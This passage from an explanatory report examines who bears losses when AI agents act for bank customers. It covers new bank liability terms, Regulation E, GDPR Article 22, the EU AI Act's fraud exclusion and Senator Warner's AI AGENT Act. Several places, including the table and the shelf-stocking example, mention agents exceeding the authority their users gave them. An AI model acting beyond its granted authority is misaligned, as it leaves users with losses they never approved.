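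Card network rules may matter as much as the law, since the networks already promise cardholders more protection than the law requires. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells tools for payment disputes, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for the actions of an agent's provider.

### The banks' warnings and the reply

The banks that restricted outside agents in October also changed their terms. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes new terms at Wells Fargo, in effect since 24 November, under which the customer authorises every transaction their agent starts. Wells Fargo also disclaims any duty to monitor agents. A similar term at Chase applies from 1 January 2027. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* reports that Chase's ban on outsiders using customers'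 logins took effect on 27 October, and quotes the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as saying "There's a liability transfer."

In November, Ally, Citi and Chase warned customers about the risks of using AI services. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Ally told customers by email that these services could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions, and cause significant losses. Citi said on its website and app that customers could be liable for an assistant's errors. Chase said it might not be able to reverse authorised transactions. Customers who use Citi's own AI tools face no extra liability, according to TechRadar, which gives those tools an advantage over outside ones.

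Black Enterprise notes that these warnings do not automatically override federal law. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, consumers cannot sign away the rights it gives them. If the law treats a transfer as unauthorised, a clause calling it authorised can't make the customer pay. But if a customer gave an agent her password and it exceeded what she allowed, the bank's terms may only restate the existing rule. The new terms are most open to challenge in doubtful cases, such as when the agent had read-only permission, and in the clear case where the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers.

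The National Law Review advises banks to give customers a working way to withdraw an agent's access. A bank might record the agent's name when a customer calls and then replace the customer's login. If the bank keeps accepting the old login, it will find it hard to blame the customer.

In an August letter to members of Congress, sent before the warnings, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) argued that consumer protection law applies whether or not a company uses AI. It opposed exemptions for the industry because they would shift the cost of misconduct to the people harmed. The banks can reply that they did not choose the outside agent or see the customer's instructions. But they are better placed than most customers to notice an unusual transfer, and a bank that bears none of the loss has less reason to look for one.

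Regulators don't appear to have settled the question. The Consumer Bankers Association found no specific federal guidance on agents in consumer payments in January 2026, and Chargeflow still found none applying the test of authority to agents in November. The Federal Reserve declined to comment in October, according to The Paypers, though officials reportedly believe the law may need clarifying. The CFPB is rewriting its rule on access to bank data, including who counts as a consumer's authorised representative. That rule could affect how agents connect to accounts without settling who pays for their mistakes.

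Courts may be the first to decide who is responsible. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer law. Customers may have to bring cases without much help from the CFPB, which closed 1,327 of its 1,552 open supervisory actions in the year to June 2026, according to Money Talks News.

### Rights of people whom a system acts upon

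Regulation E offers little to someone whose bank has frozen their account, because a freeze is not a transfer. The National Consumer Law Center explains that American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but banks have no such general duty when they close or freeze an account. The customer is entitled to a notice if the bank used a report from a consumer reporting agency, but the notice does not have to give the reasons. The organisation wants Congress to make banks give reasons and to give customers a right to dispute the decision.

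It also argues that no law requires a bank to freeze an account merely because it suspects fraud. The bank may only have to file a suspicious activity report. It cites a sample of large banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports, or 4 per cent of the alerts. Law enforcement responded to a median of 4 per cent of those reports. The bank trade group that collected the figures concluded that 90 to 95 per cent of the people reported were probably innocent, which goes too far because the police may ignore a sound report for lack of time. The figures still show that a report alone establishes little.

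Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A freeze that stops someone paying the rent would probably qualify, but a one-hour hold might not. The right doesn't depend on the technology, so a decision based on Bank of America's three simple indicators could qualify, as could one made by a neural network.

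Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automatic freezes but does not ban them. It allows decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law has to provide the safeguards, so a customer whose bank relies on money-laundering law may have weaker rights. The GDPR's introductory text mentions fraud monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise. The UK has since relaxed its own version of the rule.

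In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether producing a credit score can itself be a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency explained its general method but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. In February 2025, the court held in a second case that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

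The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells fraud scores to banks. The firm may be making the decisions if a bank freezes almost every account that scores above 900, but it probably is not if bank staff investigate each case and often disagree with the score.

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, but the credit category expressly excludes AI for detecting financial fraud. A bank's fraud filter is therefore exempt from the duties on human oversight and record-keeping that would apply to its credit model, and a customer whose account is frozen does not get the Act's right to an explanation. The exclusion keeps compliance work from slowing down fraud detection. It also rests on the assumption that a wrong fraud flag does less harm than a wrong credit score, which is doubtful for someone who can't reach their wages.

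A system like Michigan's might count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which has a separate high-risk category for public authorities' decisions to grant, cut or reclaim essential benefits. That category does not include the exclusion for fraud detection. The system would still have to meet the Act's definition of AI, which leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people. Bank of America's indicators might fall outside the Act for that reason.

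The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it does not allocate losses, such as those from a wrongly frozen payment. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, its duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 and most of its other provisions since 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

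### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would address some of the gaps in American law. He released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. It covers "custodial user agents", which act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. They would generally have to keep real-time records of their actions, and NIST would identify or develop standards for checking that a user has delegated authority, according to Luitel.

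The June draft went beyond record-keeping. Under it, agents would owe their users fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that a trustee owes (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). An assistant supplied by a large shopping site would have to serve the shopper's interests, not the site's. The Federal Trade Commission would also keep a register of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

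A US senator's draft legislation would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to admit the AI agents their users choose. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* lists personal finance among the services it covers, so it might force some of the largest banks to admit the agents they now block. The draft would also bar agents from using customers' data for advertising.

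Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require records linking a user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment. That link was missing in the case of the unwanted shirt. The bill had not become law by November 2026, when Chargeflow found no American, British or EU law in force written for purchases by agents. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, Warner will have to introduce it again.

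### Where the rules leave gaps

The table applies three of these rules to the five failures of authority. The contracts column shows whether an outsider can enforce the deal against the deployer or principal.

| Failure | Contract attribution | Regulation E | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never granted | Usually binding | Protects a customer who gave no access; unclear if the login was for reading only | Unlawful unless a contract, law or consent allows it |
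| Vague terms | Usually binding | Unclear what the agent had authority to do | No specific answer |
| Exceeded | Binding unless the other side should have noticed | Customer usually pays if they gave the login | Often a right to contest the decision |
| Expired or withdrawn | Unclear if the other side was never told | Customer protected after telling the bank | Consent can end, but another legal ground may remain |
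| Wrong facts | Usually binding; mistake rarely helps | No help with an otherwise authorised payment | Often a right to human review |

These rules fit vague instructions worst. If a shopkeeper tells an agent to keep the shelves full and it signs a two-year supply contract, the supplier can probably enforce the contract. It is much less clear whether the shopkeeper can recover the money from the agent's provider. A human buying agent who carelessly misread the instruction might owe compensation, but a program can't, and the provider's terms of service may exclude the provider's liability. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would sue over small losses, given legal costs and clauses that send disputes to private arbitration. Warner's fiduciary duties would give users a stronger claim against a disloyal agent, but may not help when a loyal agent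 misunderstands an instruction.

A different gap appears when a system acts on mistaken facts. A man whose bank confuses him with someone on a sanctions list has no contract with the software firm that matched the names. Article 22 may not help him if sanctions law authorises the decision, and the bill in Congress covers agents that act on a user's behalf, so it does not apply to sanctions filters. His best claim is probably against the bank, for failing to check his date of birth before freezing the account or for taking too long to correct the error.

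When a customer withdraws an agent's authority, who bears the loss from a later payment can depend on whom she told. Suppose she switches off her shopping agent on Monday, and on Tuesday an instruction already in its queue takes $300 from her bank account. Under Regulation E, a transfer made by a person she gave her login to doesn't count as unauthorized unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Telling only the agent's provider may therefore leave her with the loss.
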